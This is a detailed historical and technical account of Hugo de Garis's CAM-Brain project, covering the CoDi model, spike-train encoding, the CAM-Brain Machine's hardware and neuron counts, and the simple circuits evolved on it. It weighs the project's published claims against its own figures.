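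In the meantime the CAM-8 could produce large numbers of neurons. De Garis wrote in *A 50,000 Neuron Artificial Brain* that its 32 million cells had room for roughly 50,000. By April 1996 his group had a version with more memory, and also had an eight-square-metre poster of 100,000 neurons with their axons and dendrites. De Garis did not report any task that these neurons performed together, but he expected the world to "sit up and take notice."

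### The third dimension

In three dimensions, trails can pass over and under each other, so axons can reach distant modules. Each cell has six neighbours instead of four. A trail has a central cell with four differently coloured cells around it, and the growth signals "turn green" and "turn blue" are used in place of the flat version's left and right. The three-dimensional version has 15 kinds of growth signal instead of six.

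De Garis expected each neuron in this version to have hundreds or even thousands of synapses, so that losing one would hardly affect its behaviour. Small mutations would then cause small changes in fitness, which a genetic algorithm needs. Late in 1995 he tested whether there would be enough room for so many synapses by evolving two neurons to form as many as possible in spaces of different sizes. Doubling the space roughly doubled the number of synapses. He wrote that the whole project would have been in doubt if the trails had blocked each other as they did in two dimensions.

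The same test shows a conflict between de Garis's aims of having very many neurons and having very well-connected ones, both of which his case for the project relied on. The largest space had 442,368 cells, and the best result in it was about 235 synapses, or one for every 1,900 cells. His plan for a billion neurons gave each one only 25,000 cells, enough for about 13 synapses at that density, or 27 if the 235 was a count per neuron. Hundreds of synapses per neuron would require many times more memory.

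The number of rules also grew. De Garis later remembered writing roughly 60,000, but his 1996 report gives more than 160,000, which is probably more accurate because he recorded it while doing the work. Each rule has to apply in all 24 orientations of a cube, which makes nearly four million entries, and the CAM-8's table had room for only 65,536. The flat version, with about 45,000 entries, fitted. The three-dimensional one did not, even though the evolution times tabulated for networks of 40 neurons or more were based on running three-dimensional networks on the CAM-8. His student Felix Gers thought he could make it fit.

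De Garis got the three-dimensional version to work after about two years, but by then he was losing faith in it. He was lonely at ATR, where his manager preferred one person per project, and his model was far too complicated to put directly into electronics. In 1996 he gave Gers a list of the features a simpler model would need.

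## The simplified neural model that fitted on chips, 1996 to 1998

De Garis's three-dimensional model, with its huge table of rules, was too complicated for the chips of 1996. A workstation can keep one copy of the table in memory and use it for each cell in turn, but a machine that updates all its cells at once needs a separate circuit for each cell to work out its next state.

De Garis and colleagues settled on the Xilinx XC6264, a chip with 16,384 logic cells, each of which could compute a simple function and store one bit. They eventually fitted a block of 192 automaton cells onto each chip, which left about 85 logic cells per automaton cell. To connect the block to the neighbouring chips, they needed a wire for each of the 208 cell faces on its outside. At one wire per bit, the eight-bit signals of the old model would have required 1,664 wires, but the chip's package had only 560 contacts.

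De Garis had heard of a simpler approach by the end of 1995. In John von Neumann's original cellular automaton, trails were one cell wide instead of three, and each cell's state included the direction in which it passed signals. De Garis's colleague Jacqueline Signorini told him that networks built this way would be denser and wouldn't need a look-up table. He thought rewriting the model might be a good task for his next graduate student.

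The model that Felix Gers devised in the summer of 1996 has both features. Its name, CoDi, stands for "Collect and Distribute", because dendrites collect signals and axons distribute them. With this model, Gers and de Garis (1997) could grow several million neurons in 128 million cells on the CAM-8. De Garis had earlier allowed 25,000 cells per neuron, which would have limited the same space to about 5,000 neurons.

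The team then simplified CoDi further, cutting every signal to a single bit, so that it would fit on the XC6264. ATR committed to that chip on 24 December 1996, when it signed a contract for the machine with the hardware designer Michael Korkin. Leitl (1997) passed on de Garis's announcement of the contract in *"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*

The CAM-8 could run CoDi, but too slowly to build a brain. Evolving one module could take 60,000 trials of up to 1,000 ticks each. With 13,824 cells in a module, that meant up to 829 billion cell updates, or 69 minutes on the CAM-8, and 10,000 modules would take about 500 days. The finished brain would also have been too slow to control a robot. De Garis and colleagues wanted to update each module 50 to 100 times per round, with 10 to 20 rounds a second, but the CAM-8 could update 10,000 modules only 1.4 times a second.

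### How a circuit grows

A CoDi module starts as a cube of blank cells, 24 on each side. The cube wraps around, so a fibre that grows out through the top comes back in through the bottom. Every cell holds a six-bit growth instruction, such as to grow straight on, turn left, split into three branches or block growth.

Before growth starts, the program turns some blank cells, chosen at random, into neurons. It allows at most one neuron in each block of 2 × 2 × 3 cells, so a module can have up to 1,152. Each neuron continually alternates between sending "grow axon" signals through the face that will be its output and "grow dendrite" signals through the faces that will be its inputs.

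A blank cell that receives a growth signal becomes an axon cell or a dendrite cell, depending on the signal. It then passes the signal to other blank cells in the directions set by its instruction. If a neuron's output faces east and the next two cells in that direction hold the instructions "straight" and "turn left", both cells become axon cells, but the second sends the growth signal north. The third cell to the east stays blank unless another fibre reaches it.

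The chromosome consists mostly of the instructions, which take up 13,824 × 6 = 82,944 of its 91,008 bits. The other 8,064 bits come to exactly seven for each of the 1,152 possible neurons, and presumably record where the neurons are, which way they face and which of their inputs are inhibitory.

In the old model, a change near the start of the growth sequence could affect everything that grew afterwards. Each CoDi instruction stays in its own cell, so a mutation alters only the fibre that passes through that cell and whatever grows beyond it. If no fibre reaches the cell, the mutation has no effect. Many mutations should therefore have little or no effect, which helps a genetic algorithm. Since fibres grow only into blank cells, Gers also avoided the collision rules that had made de Garis's work miserable.

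A synapse is a place where an output face of an axon cell touches an input face of a dendrite cell. *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) uses three short formulas to define how all three kinds of cell signal.

### How signals travel

After growth finishes, the cells keep their roles and carry spike trains, sequences of 1s and 0s where each 1 is a spike. An axon cell has one input and copies it to its five other faces. A dendrite cell has five inputs and one output. It combines the inputs by exclusive-or, so it outputs a 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If one or three spikes arrive in a tick, the cell outputs one spike, but if two arrive, they cancel each other.

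A neuron also has five inputs and one output. Each input is either excitatory, adding 1 to a running total for every spike, or inhibitory, subtracting 1. The neuron keeps the total in a four-bit accumulator and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. In their software simulations, Buller and colleagues used a threshold of 1 and reset the total to zero after each spike. A neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, and an inhibitory input, C, might then behave as follows.

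| Tick | A | B | C | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, then reset to 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Buller and colleagues described the cells slightly differently from de Garis and colleagues. In Buller's version, neurons have two outputs and four inputs, and dendrites combine signals by ordinary "or", so two simultaneous spikes merge into one instead of cancelling as they do under de Garis's exclusive-or. The exclusive-or version is probably closer to the hardware as first designed, because Korkin co-wrote that description.

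A signal no longer weakens with distance along a dendrite, but it takes one tick to cross each cell. If an axon reaches a neuron by two routes, one of 5 cells and the other of 9, a single spike arrives twice, four ticks apart. Evolution can therefore adjust timing by changing the lengths of the fibres, but it can no longer set a finely graded weight for a connection. One neuron can influence another more strongly only by reaching more of its inputs, or by reaching the same input at several times.

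De Garis and colleagues defended the one-bit signal by noting that real axons also carry all-or-nothing spikes. The comparison is incomplete because real synapses vary in strength, while CoDi inputs count only as plus or minus one. The team admitted that the restriction was severe and might have made the modules less evolvable. The networks in de Garis's doctoral work used signals of eight to ten bits and evolved very well. A small mutation could change such a signal slightly, say from 140 to 138, whereas a spike can only appear, disappear or move to another tick. They hoped to return to larger signals when better chips became available.

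### No learning after evolution

A CoDi circuit does not learn. Its wiring stays fixed once evolution has finished, whatever signals pass through it. McLennan (1999) stressed this point in *Building Artificial Brains*, a review he wrote as a student for a course taught by Douglas Hofstadter. De Garis and colleagues had expected tens of thousands of interacting modules to be difficult enough even if none of them ever changed. Until recently, they had also seen no way to make CoDi modules learn.

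By December 1998 they thought, but had not tested, that CoDi circuits might have a kind of memory. Many of the circuits contain loops, so signals might keep circulating after the input has stopped, as a trace of a past event.

To test this, they proposed evolving a module that could be conditioned like one of Pavlov's dogs, with one input for meat and another for a bell. The module should give a high output for meat alone and a low output for the bell alone, with all signals cleared after each test. In a third test, it would receive meat and the bell together, then the bell alone without clearing the signals in between. This time the bell should produce a high output.

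A circuit that switches on when meat arrives and stays on would pass all three of these tests even if it ignored the bell. To rule it out, the experimenter would have to present meat alone and then the bell, again without clearing the signals, and require a low output for the bell. De Garis and colleagues wrote that they would need to add some negative cases but did not specify them.

Buller and colleagues later showed in software that a CoDi module can at least store a bit. They evolved a module that starts firing rapidly after four consecutive spikes at one input and stops after four at another. It responded correctly in all 32 test cases that they had not used to evolve it. It also worked with three spikes, and nearly as well with two, but not with one. This supports the idea that a fixed circuit can have memory, but the module did not learn any new association, because the same two inputs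 always switch it on and off.

### What a spike train means

Because the signals were one bit each, the team had to decide what number a string of ones and zeros stood for. A robot's motor needs a number, such as an angle, and so does a genetic algorithm that compares a circuit's output with a target.

De Garis and colleagues rejected the obvious method, counting the spikes in a fixed period, because they considered it too slow. A count over 100 ticks can distinguish 101 values, but it takes all 100 ticks to complete. They expected signals to pass through 20 or 30 modules in succession, and if each module had to wait for a full count, a chain of 20 would take 2,000 ticks. They imagined someone waving a finger in front of the robot kitten and getting a reaction many seconds later.

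They also tried counting how many output neurons fired at the same tick. This gave a number immediately, but it fluctuated too much to be useful. They eventually settled on Spike Interval Information Coding, which produces a number at every tick based on the gaps between recent spikes. Korkin, Nawa and de Garis (1998) presented the method in *A Spike Interval Information Coding Representation for ATR's CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, a paper given at a conference in Lausanne.

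The method uses a filter, a fixed list of numbers. Each spike adds a copy of the filter to the output, beginning at the tick when the spike arrives, and overlapping copies add up. If *s* is the spike train and *h* is the filter, the output at tick *t* is

*y*(*t*) = *h*(0)*s*(*t*) + *h*(1)*s*(*t* − 1) + *h*(2)*s*(*t* − 2) + …

This operation is called convolution. De Garis and colleagues illustrated it with the spike train 1101001, written earliest bit first, and a shortened filter of 1, 4, 9, 5, −2. The train has spikes at ticks 0, 1, 3 and 6.

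| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike at 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | | |
| Spike at 1 | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | |
| Spike at 3 | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | |
| Spike at 6 | | | | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | −2 |

At tick 3, for example, the output is 5 + 9 + 1 = 15. The intervals between spikes matter because they determine how the copies overlap. Two spikes at successive ticks give 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2, with a peak of 14. If the same two spikes are five ticks apart, they give two separate peaks of 9. Counting the spikes over ten ticks would give 2 in both cases.

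The code can also represent more values in a short stretch of signal. With this filter, the last five bits can produce every whole number from −2 to 19, or 22 different values, while counting the 1s in five bits gives only six. The filter has to be chosen well for this to work, and according to McLennan, the team found theirs with a genetic algorithm.

To evolve a module, the experimenter specifies a target curve. The machine converts the module's spikes into a curve and adds up the absolute differences between the two curves at every tick. A smaller total means a fitter module. De Garis and colleagues could therefore specify the output they wanted as a curve, without working out which spikes the module should produce.

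### Turning a curve into spikes

A robot's sensors produce curves, so the team also needed to convert in the opposite direction. They used the Hough Spiker Algorithm, which compares the filter with the next few values of the curve at each tick. If no filter value is larger than the curve value at the same position, the algorithm writes a 1 and subtracts the filter from the curve. Otherwise it writes a 0 and leaves the curve unchanged.

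The algorithm goes through these steps on the output of the previous example. The second column shows what remains of the curve after any earlier subtractions.

| Tick | Next five values | Filter 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 fits? | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5, 13, 15, 7 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 10, 9, 7 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 4, 9, 6 | no, 1 is more than 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 9, 6, 2 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 9 | no | 0 |
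| 5 | 0, 1, 4, 9, 5 | no | 0 |
| 6 | 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 | yes, exactly | 1 |

The bits are 1101001, the original spike train, and the last subtraction leaves nothing but zeros.

The recovery is perfect because the curve was a sum of copies of the filter. Most curves are not such sums, so the algorithm can only approximate them. When de Garis and colleagues converted an arbitrary smooth curve into spikes and back, the result was jagged but differed from the original by only about 2 per cent.

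De Garis and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well as long as the signal stayed well above zero and did not change too quickly compared with the length of the filter. With the short filter, a steady signal of 8 produces no spikes, because the 9 in the filter never fits under it, and the signal comes back as zero. A one-tick peak of 20 with zeros on both sides also disappears, because the filter fits only if the signal has some height on either side of the peak. They suggested adding a constant to every signal before converting it and making sure that signals changed slowly.

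De Garis and colleagues recognized that an accurate conversion did not guarantee that a module could evolve to produce the right spikes. They had evolved a module whose spikes traced a sine curve quite well. But they had found the Hough algorithm only recently, and in most of their experiments up to December 1998 they had specified the inputs and outputs directly as bits.

### Later use in spiking networks

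Buller and colleagues used both conversions at ATR to prepare moving pictures for CoDi modules. Researchers outside the project then began using the Hough algorithm with other kinds of spiking neural network. Schrauwen and Van Campenhout (2003), at Ghent University in Belgium, worked out an optimal threshold for the algorithm in *BSA, a fast and accurate spike train encoding scheme* and introduced a successor, Ben's Spiker Algorithm (BSA).

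BSA can produce a spike even if the filter rises above the curve at some points. It adds up the absolute differences between the curve and the filter, and compares this sum with the sum of the curve's absolute values. If the first sum is smaller by at least a set threshold, the algorithm writes a 1. For the steady signal of 8, the differences are 7, 4, 1, 3 and 10, which add up to 25, while the curve's five values add up to 40. With a threshold of 10, BSA therefore produces a spike where the Hough algorithm produced none.

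*A Survey of Encoding Techniques for Signal Processing in Spiking Neural Networks* (Auge, Hille and colleagues, 2021) lists the Hough algorithm as the predecessor of BSA. *Efficient spike encoding algorithms for neuromorphic speech recognition* (2022) describes BSA as widely used for time series. *Evaluation of Neuromorphic Spike Encoding of Sound Using Information Theory* (2022) compares it with three other methods, and *A PyTorch-Compatible Spike Encoding Framework for Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Applications* (2025) includes it as a ready-made option.

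The original HSA is also still in use, in the Python library Spikify. Its documentation page, *Hough Spiker (HSA) Encoding*, recommends the method for its simplicity, since it needs no tuning once the user has chosen a filter. The page also warns that the reconstructed signal always falls below the original signal, that errors build up over time, and that the method can fail if the filter contains negative numbers. The −2 in de Garis's example did no harm only because the curve was an exact sum of filters.

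BSA still has some trouble with small values. *Local Spike Timing Enables Gradient-based Learning in Neural Microcircuits* (2026) uses its own encoder, based on BSA, and compresses every input into the range from 0.1 to 1 to avoid errors near zero. De Garis and colleagues had proposed much the same remedy in 1998, which was to add a constant.

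## The CAM-Brain Machine and its neuron counts, 1997 to 2000

Michael Korkin's company Genobyte, of Boulder, Colorado, built the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) to evolve CoDi modules and then run tens of thousands of them together as a brain. The machine had only enough circuitry for one module at a time, so the others stayed in memory. To run a brain, it had to load each module in turn into the same cube of cells, let it signal briefly, save its output and go on to the next.

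### One cube on 72 chips

Korkin wired 72 Xilinx XC6264 chips together in a 6 × 4 × 3 pattern. Each chip held a block of 4 × 6 × 8 cells, so together they formed one module, a cube 24 cells on each side. Each chip sat on its own small circuit board with 16 megabytes of memory, and the boards plugged into one large backplane with more than 30,000 contacts.

De Garis and colleagues divided the machine into six units.

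| Unit | Job |
|---|---|
| Cellular automata module | The cube of cells in which a circuit grows and signals |
| Genotype and phenotype memory | Holds the chromosomes during evolution and the finished circuits during a brain run |
| Fitness evaluation unit | Compares a circuit's output with the target |
| Genetic algorithm unit | Breeds the next generation |
| Module interconnection memory | Lists which module's output feeds which module's input |
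| External interface | Exchanges signals with a robot or other device |

All 13,824 cells update at every clock tick, so at its top speed of 11 megahertz the machine performs 152 billion cell updates a second, 760 times as many as the CAM-8 could. In November 1999 Korkin gave Buller and colleagues a revised specification with a top speed of 9.47 megahertz, which lowers the figure to 131 billion.

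De Garis and colleagues estimated that the CBM matched between 1,000 and 10,000 personal computers of the time. The comparison applies only to this algorithm, which suits a machine that performs the same simple operation in thousands of places at once.

Korkin gave every cell the same fixed circuit, and the chromosome only selected which of its functions the cell performed, whereas Thompson had evolved the wiring of the chip itself. In *An artificial brain*, an article for a general audience, de Garis and Korkin (2001) praised the Xilinx family because it could accept random configurations "without blowing up". This reason for choosing the chip is less important than it sounds, because the CBM never sent it random configurations. The CBM did need to change the contents of the cells very quickly, and the XC6264 was good at that too.

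### Evolving a module

The experimenter chose the module's input and output points, the signals to feed in, and the target curve. An ordinary PC connected to the CBM managed the population of chromosomes. The CBM then tested each chromosome in three steps.

1. It loaded the growth instructions into the cells and let the fibres grow for several hundred ticks.
2. It fed stored spike trains into the module, one bit of each per tick. The 1998 design allowed 180 inputs and the final one 188.
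3. The fitness unit compared the output with the target curve as the spikes emerged, so the score was ready at the last tick.

Once the whole population had scores, the PC selected the parents and the cube bred them. Every cell had registers for its part of the two parents' chromosomes and the offspring's, plus a crossover mask and a mutation mask. For example, a cell's six-bit instruction might be 101100 in one parent and 011010 in the other. If a crossover mask of 111000 takes the first three bits from the first parent and the rest from the second, the offspring gets 101010. A mutation mask of 000001 then flips the last bit, giving 101011. Because all the cells could do this at once, producing a new chromosome of 91,008 bits took nanoseconds.

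Testing was also fast. A test of 1,000 ticks at 11 megahertz took 91 microseconds, whereas Thompson had needed five seconds to test each of his circuits. The CBM was this fast because both the input and the target were patterns in memory. If the score had depended on how far a real robot walked, each test would have taken as long as the walk.

### How long did a run take?

De Garis advertised the CBM as evolving a module in about a second. Since every cell updates at each tick, the number of cells does not affect the time, which is simply

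trials × ticks per trial ÷ clock speed.

The largest runs have 60,000 trials of 1,000 ticks each, or 60 million ticks in total. They take about 5.5 seconds at 11 megahertz and 6.3 seconds at 9.47 megahertz, compared with 69 minutes on the CAM-8.

The claim of one second fits a smaller run of 10,000 trials. In the announcement that Leitl passed on, de Garis had assumed a population of 100 and about 100 generations, which would take 0.9 seconds at 1,000 ticks per trial. Later descriptions still gave the time as one second, but for "tens of thousands" of trials, which would be possible only if each trial were much shorter than 1,000 ticks.

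Even the smaller run took longer than 0.9 seconds on the real machine. In their first report of evolution on the hardware, de Garis and colleagues wrote that 100 generations of 100 circuits took "a few seconds". The 0.9 seconds covers only 1,000 ticks per trial, so growth and the exchanges with the PC after every generation may have added time. By 2002 de Garis and Korkin had changed the claim in their abstract to "in seconds".

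The difference hardly mattered in practice, because designing the modules would take much longer than evolving them. The final version could store at most 64,640 modules, which would take less than five days to evolve at 6.3 seconds each, or about three weeks at half a minute each. De Garis and colleagues assumed that a person would need half an hour to think up a module's task, signals and connections. That comes to more than 32,000 hours for the whole set, or about two years of work for eight people. De Garis and Korkin wrote that it would take 16 people, which fits their figure of 30 minutes per module only if everyone spends half the time on something else. Both estimates also assume that every module evolves successfully at the first attempt.

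### Running a whole brain

After a module had evolved, the machine stored its circuit in memory. People then decided how to connect the modules and drew the connections with ordinary circuit-design software. De Garis and Korkin gave the example of a link from the second output of module 3,102 to the 134th input of module 63,195.

During a brain run, each module occupied the cube for 96 ticks. The machine loaded the module's circuit along with the spike trains that its source modules had most recently produced, ran it, and saved as many as four output trains of 96 bits each. While one module ran, the machine loaded the next into a second set of registers so the cube was never idle.

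In the 1998 design, each module's share of the memory was about 36,000 bytes, or 500 bytes per chip. Each chip could load 66 megabytes a second, so loading 500 bytes took about 7.6 microseconds. A visit of 96 ticks at 11 megahertz lasted 8.7 microseconds, which left just enough time for the load.

The more modules a brain had, the fewer times a second the machine could visit each one. De Garis and colleagues calculated that with 32,768 modules, each would run for about 288 ticks a second, spread over three visits. That figure is for the middle clock setting of 9.42 megahertz; the top setting would have given 336. Their minimum for controlling a robot was 50 ticks ten times a second, or 500 ticks a second, so the machine fell well short of it at full size.

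The final version was slower still, because it had nearly twice as many modules and a lower top clock speed. The table shows how the number of modules affects the speed at 9.47 megahertz.

| Modules | Neurons, at most | Ticks per module per second | Visits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,930 | 5.7 million | 1,921 | 20 |
| 9,860 | 11.4 million | 960 | 10 |
| 18,940 | 21.8 million | 500 | 5.2 |
| 32,768 | 37.7 million | 289 | 3.0 |
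| 64,640 | 74.5 million | 147 | 1.5 |

A brain of 18,940 modules would get the required 500 ticks, but in about five long visits a second instead of ten short ones. Ten visits a second of 96 ticks each would limit the brain to about 9,860 modules, close to the 10,000-module brain that de Garis and colleagues had used to show that the CAM-8 was too slow. The CBM therefore solved the problem they had set, for a brain of around 11 million neurons. But several of their papers described the 75-million-neuron version as fast enough to control robots in real time, which contradicts their own minimum. Buller and colleagues were more careful in their conclusion, writing "near real-time".

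Signals were also delayed between modules. If a module runs just before the one that feeds it, it receives a signal that is almost a full round old. A round of 64,640 modules takes 0.66 seconds, so a signal passing through a chain of 20 modules in the worst possible order would need about 12 seconds. The team had rejected spike counting to avoid this kind of delay. Loading the modules in the order of the chain would remove most of it, but no order can avoid the delay at every link in a loop, and feedback between modules creates loops.

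De Garis and colleagues wrote that a 288-bit spike train could carry about 72 bytes of information, which is impossible because 288 bits are only 36 bytes. They used the 72 bytes to calculate that the neurons of a full brain would process 13.5 gigabytes a second. In the 1999 specification, a 120-bit train carried about 5 bytes, which is possible, and the total had dropped to about 1.8 gigabytes a second even though the number of neurons had doubled.

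### From 38 million neurons to 75 million

Each module could hold 1,152 neurons, so the 1998 design, with 32,768 modules, could hold 37,748,736. The final version, with 64,640 modules, could hold 74,465,280. De Garis usually rounded this figure to 75 million, and once, in his 2001 manuscript, to "nearly 100 million".

Korkin achieved the increase without adding chips. Both specifications list 72 FPGAs and 1.18 gigabytes of memory for circuits, so each module's share of the memory fell from about 36,000 bytes to 18,000. He had presumably found a more compact way to store a finished circuit. The machine's update speed did not rise. It could still update 1,152 neurons per tick, or 10.9 billion a second at 9.47 megahertz, regardless of the number of modules.

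### Withdrawn chips and late delivery

The contract of December 1996 promised ATR a prototype by April 1997 and the full machine by the end of that year. In *MAXIMIZING EVOLUTION SPEED & CAM-BRAIN MACHINE*, a June 1997 post to a mailing list of researchers, de Garis (1997) said that he and Korkin were about to present the prototype at a conference. He expected further machines to cost about $70,000 each, probably from 1998.

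Then Xilinx decided to take the chips off the market. According to de Garis, Korkin had to fight the company for the remaining stock, which took many months. The chips he got were untested, so he had to test them himself without the manufacturer's software. He could afford only one full-time assistant and a few part-timers. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a magazine article about Genobyte, put the team at seven, including outside experts.

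ATR received the first CBM in early 1999, more than a year late and still faulty. That November, Buller and colleagues could report only modules evolved in software. Some of these came from volunteers in Gdansk, Poland, who had run hundreds of evolutions on their home PCs.

De Garis and Korkin dated the first research use of the machine to December 1999. De Garis later wrote that true evolution experiments could begin only in mid-2000, once the machines had few enough bugs. Both dates may be right if the first six months went mostly to finding faults. Either way, the machine began useful work at least two years later than the contract had promised, and about a year before the deadline for a billion neurons.

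ATR owned the rights to the design but allowed Genobyte to sell copies. By early 2001 there were four machines. ATR and Korkin each kept one, and a Belgian speech-processing laboratory and Starlab had bought the other two. The price had reached $500,000, seven times what de Garis had expected in 1997. Because the chips were out of production, Genobyte could not have built many more without redesigning the machine.

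The hardware results that followed were about single modules. De Garis, Buller and colleagues wrote in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (2001) that individual modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them.

### The Guinness record

The CBM appeared on page 126 of the 2001 edition of the Guinness book of records. According to *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, the record was titled "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain" and was for 74.5 million artificial neurons. The profile *Hugo de Garis* gives the title as "World's Largest Artificial Brain". In September 1999, before the machine worked properly, lostkluster, a user of the technology site Slashdot, reported in *CAM-Brain* that the project was about to enter the book as the most powerful artificial brain.

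Whatever its exact wording, the record was for the machine's capacity. Nobody had evolved the 64,640 modules needed for a brain of 74.5 million neurons, so no such brain existed.

The capacity was also a theoretical maximum, because a module reaches 1,152 neurons only if every permitted position holds one. That would leave 12,672 cells for fibres, an average of 11 for all the axons and dendrites of each neuron. De Garis and colleagues described the modules they were evolving as having several hundred neurons. If the average were 400, a full set of modules would have about 26 million neurons.

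Korkin told Bioprocess Online (1999) that the network was special for its "much higher degree of biological relevance". He had some grounds for saying so, since CoDi used spikes and grew its fibres in three dimensions, which few artificial networks of the time did. But each neuron had at most five inputs, very few by biological standards, and they were all of equal strength.

Most of the neurons in a full brain would also have sent no signals directly outside their own module. Each module had four outputs, but de Garis and Korkin wrote that they usually used only one because this made evolution easier. The rest of the brain would then have received a single stream of bits from each module of up to 1,152 neurons, so a designer would have worked with 64,640 components.

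Guinness did not always judge artificial brains by their number of neurons. Its record for "Most advanced synthetic human brain" went to the Blue Brain project, which simulated a network of a million neurons on an IBM supercomputer in 2011. That is less than one seventieth of the CBM's count, but Blue Brain's neurons were far more elaborate because the project was trying to reproduce the behaviour of real brain tissue.

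### Later machines with a billion neurons

De Garis defended his shortfall in 2001 by writing that 75 million was "only one order of magnitude off" a billion. Engineers have since passed his target with neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of spiking neurons. Intel first built Pohoiki Springs, which had 100 million neurons, not many more than the CBM. In April 2024 Intel announced its successor, Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* confirms that the machine, about the size of a microwave oven, reached the laboratory in New Mexico early that year.

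Zhejiang University in China unveiled a larger system, Darwin Monkey, in 2025. It has 960 chips with up to 2.35 million neurons each, for a maximum of 2.26 billion, according to Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. The university, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Brain-like computer could shake-up future of AI*, says it is the first such computer with more than two billion neurons "based on a dedicated neuromorphic chip".

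Hala Point has 15 times as many neurons as the CBM and is much faster. Intel reports more than 240 trillion neuron operations a second, or about 209,000 per neuron, while each neuron in a full CBM brain would have been updated 147 times a second. These figures give Hala Point about 22,000 times the CBM's total throughput, although the two machines' operations are not identical. Intel says Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. It needs at most 2,600 watts, compared with 1,500 for the CBM.

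The newer machines also have many more connections. Hala Point supports 128 billion synapses, an average of 111 per neuron. Darwin Monkey has more neurons but fewer synapses, a little over 100 billion or roughly 50 per neuron, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain but adds that the machine is not intended for modelling brains.

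The CBM's neuron count reflected little more than the size of its memory. De Garis and colleagues wrote at the end of 1998 that a billion neurons was "still reachable if we really want", which was true in the sense that the machine could have held that many with enough memory. A billion neurons would have needed about 868,000 modules and, at 18,000 bytes each, some 16 gigabytes of memory. The single cube would have taken 8.8 seconds to process every module once.

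## What the evolved circuits did, and the robot kitten, 1996 to 2001

By December 1998 de Garis and colleagues had evolved CoDi modules for about half a dozen small tasks. They grew and tested all the modules in software because the first CBM had not arrived, so the results are evidence about the CoDi model but not about the machine.

### Exclusive-or

One of the first tasks was exclusive-or, in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. De Garis and colleagues thought that failure at something so simple would cast doubt on their whole approach. They gave a full-sized module two inputs and ran four tests of 64 ticks each. In each test, each input either fired at every tick or stayed silent. The fitness was the number of ticks with the correct output, at most 4 × 64 = 256.

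With a population of only 15, the best circuit scored 240 after about 20 generations, or some 300 trials.

| A | B | Target | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firing | firing | all 0s | seven 0s, one 1, then 0s | 63 |
| firing | silent | all 1s | seven 0s, then 1s | 57 |
| silent | firing | all 1s | eight 0s, then 1s | 56 |
| silent | silent | all 0s | all 0s | 64 |

The circuit lost all 16 points because of the time signals took to travel through it. Signals from A took seven ticks to affect the output, and signals from B took eight. In the first test, therefore, only A's signal had arrived for one tick, and the circuit correctly output a 1.

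The task may have been easier than it looks. In the version of CoDi that de Garis and colleagues described, every dendrite cell already computes the exclusive-or of its inputs. If their simulation did the same, evolution only had to bring two fibres together at a dendrite that led to the output.

### Timers

The timer was a harder task. The module had to produce 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros, but its inputs fired constantly and so gave no information about elapsed time. De Garis and colleagues used a smaller space of about 4,000 cells, with about 150 neurons. Each correct output earned one point in the first block, three in the second and two in the third, for a maximum of 30 + 60 + 40 = 130.

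They used a population of 24 and mutation without crossover, and got a perfect score in about 150 generations. A few days later they raised the neuron density to about 90 per cent of the maximum and needed only about 50 generations.

The unequal points helped the search by separating circuits that fire at the right time more clearly from those that never fire. A circuit that never fires is right at 50 of the 70 ticks (71 per cent) but earns only 70 of the 130 points (54 per cent).

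A perfect score doesn't show the limits of a method, so the team then tried a multiple timer with five blocks: 30 zeros, 20 ones, 24 zeros, 16 ones and 20 zeros. Each correct tick earned 12 points in the first block, then 7, 3, 2 and 1 in the later ones, so that evolution would favor circuits that got the earlier blocks right first. With a population of 30 and no crossover, the best circuit scored 597 of 624 points, or 0.957 of the maximum, after about 100 generations. It started the first burst of ones three ticks late and made each of the next three changes one tick late, so it was wrong at 6 of the 110 ticks.

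The score of 0.957 makes the circuit look slightly better than it was, because a silent circuit would have scored 452 points, or 0.72. The evolved circuit earned 145 of the remaining 172 points, or 84 per cent. That is still a good result for a search of about 3,000 trials with chromosomes of roughly 90,000 bits. De Garis and colleagues guessed that so many different circuits could do the job that evolution soon found one.

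### A switch and two detectors

De Garis and colleagues next wanted a module whose behaviour they could turn on and off. Its main input fired at every tick. The module was supposed to fire a lot while a second input, the switch, was silent, and very little while the switch was firing. They ran each case for 90 ticks and counted the ones in the output. If *a* is the count with the switch silent and *b* the count with it firing, the fitness was

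10,000 × (*a* − *b*) + 0.001 × (*a* + *b*) if *a* was larger,

100 × (*b* − *a*) + 0.001 × (*a* + *b*) if *b* was larger.

This formula rewards partial progress. A circuit with no output scores nothing, and one that fires equally in both cases gets a tiny score for having any output. A circuit that reacts to the switch in the wrong direction scores far more, because its wiring connects the switch to the output. Reacting in the right direction scores a hundred times as much. The best circuit fired 51 times with the switch silent and 9 times with it firing, for a fitness of 420,000.06.

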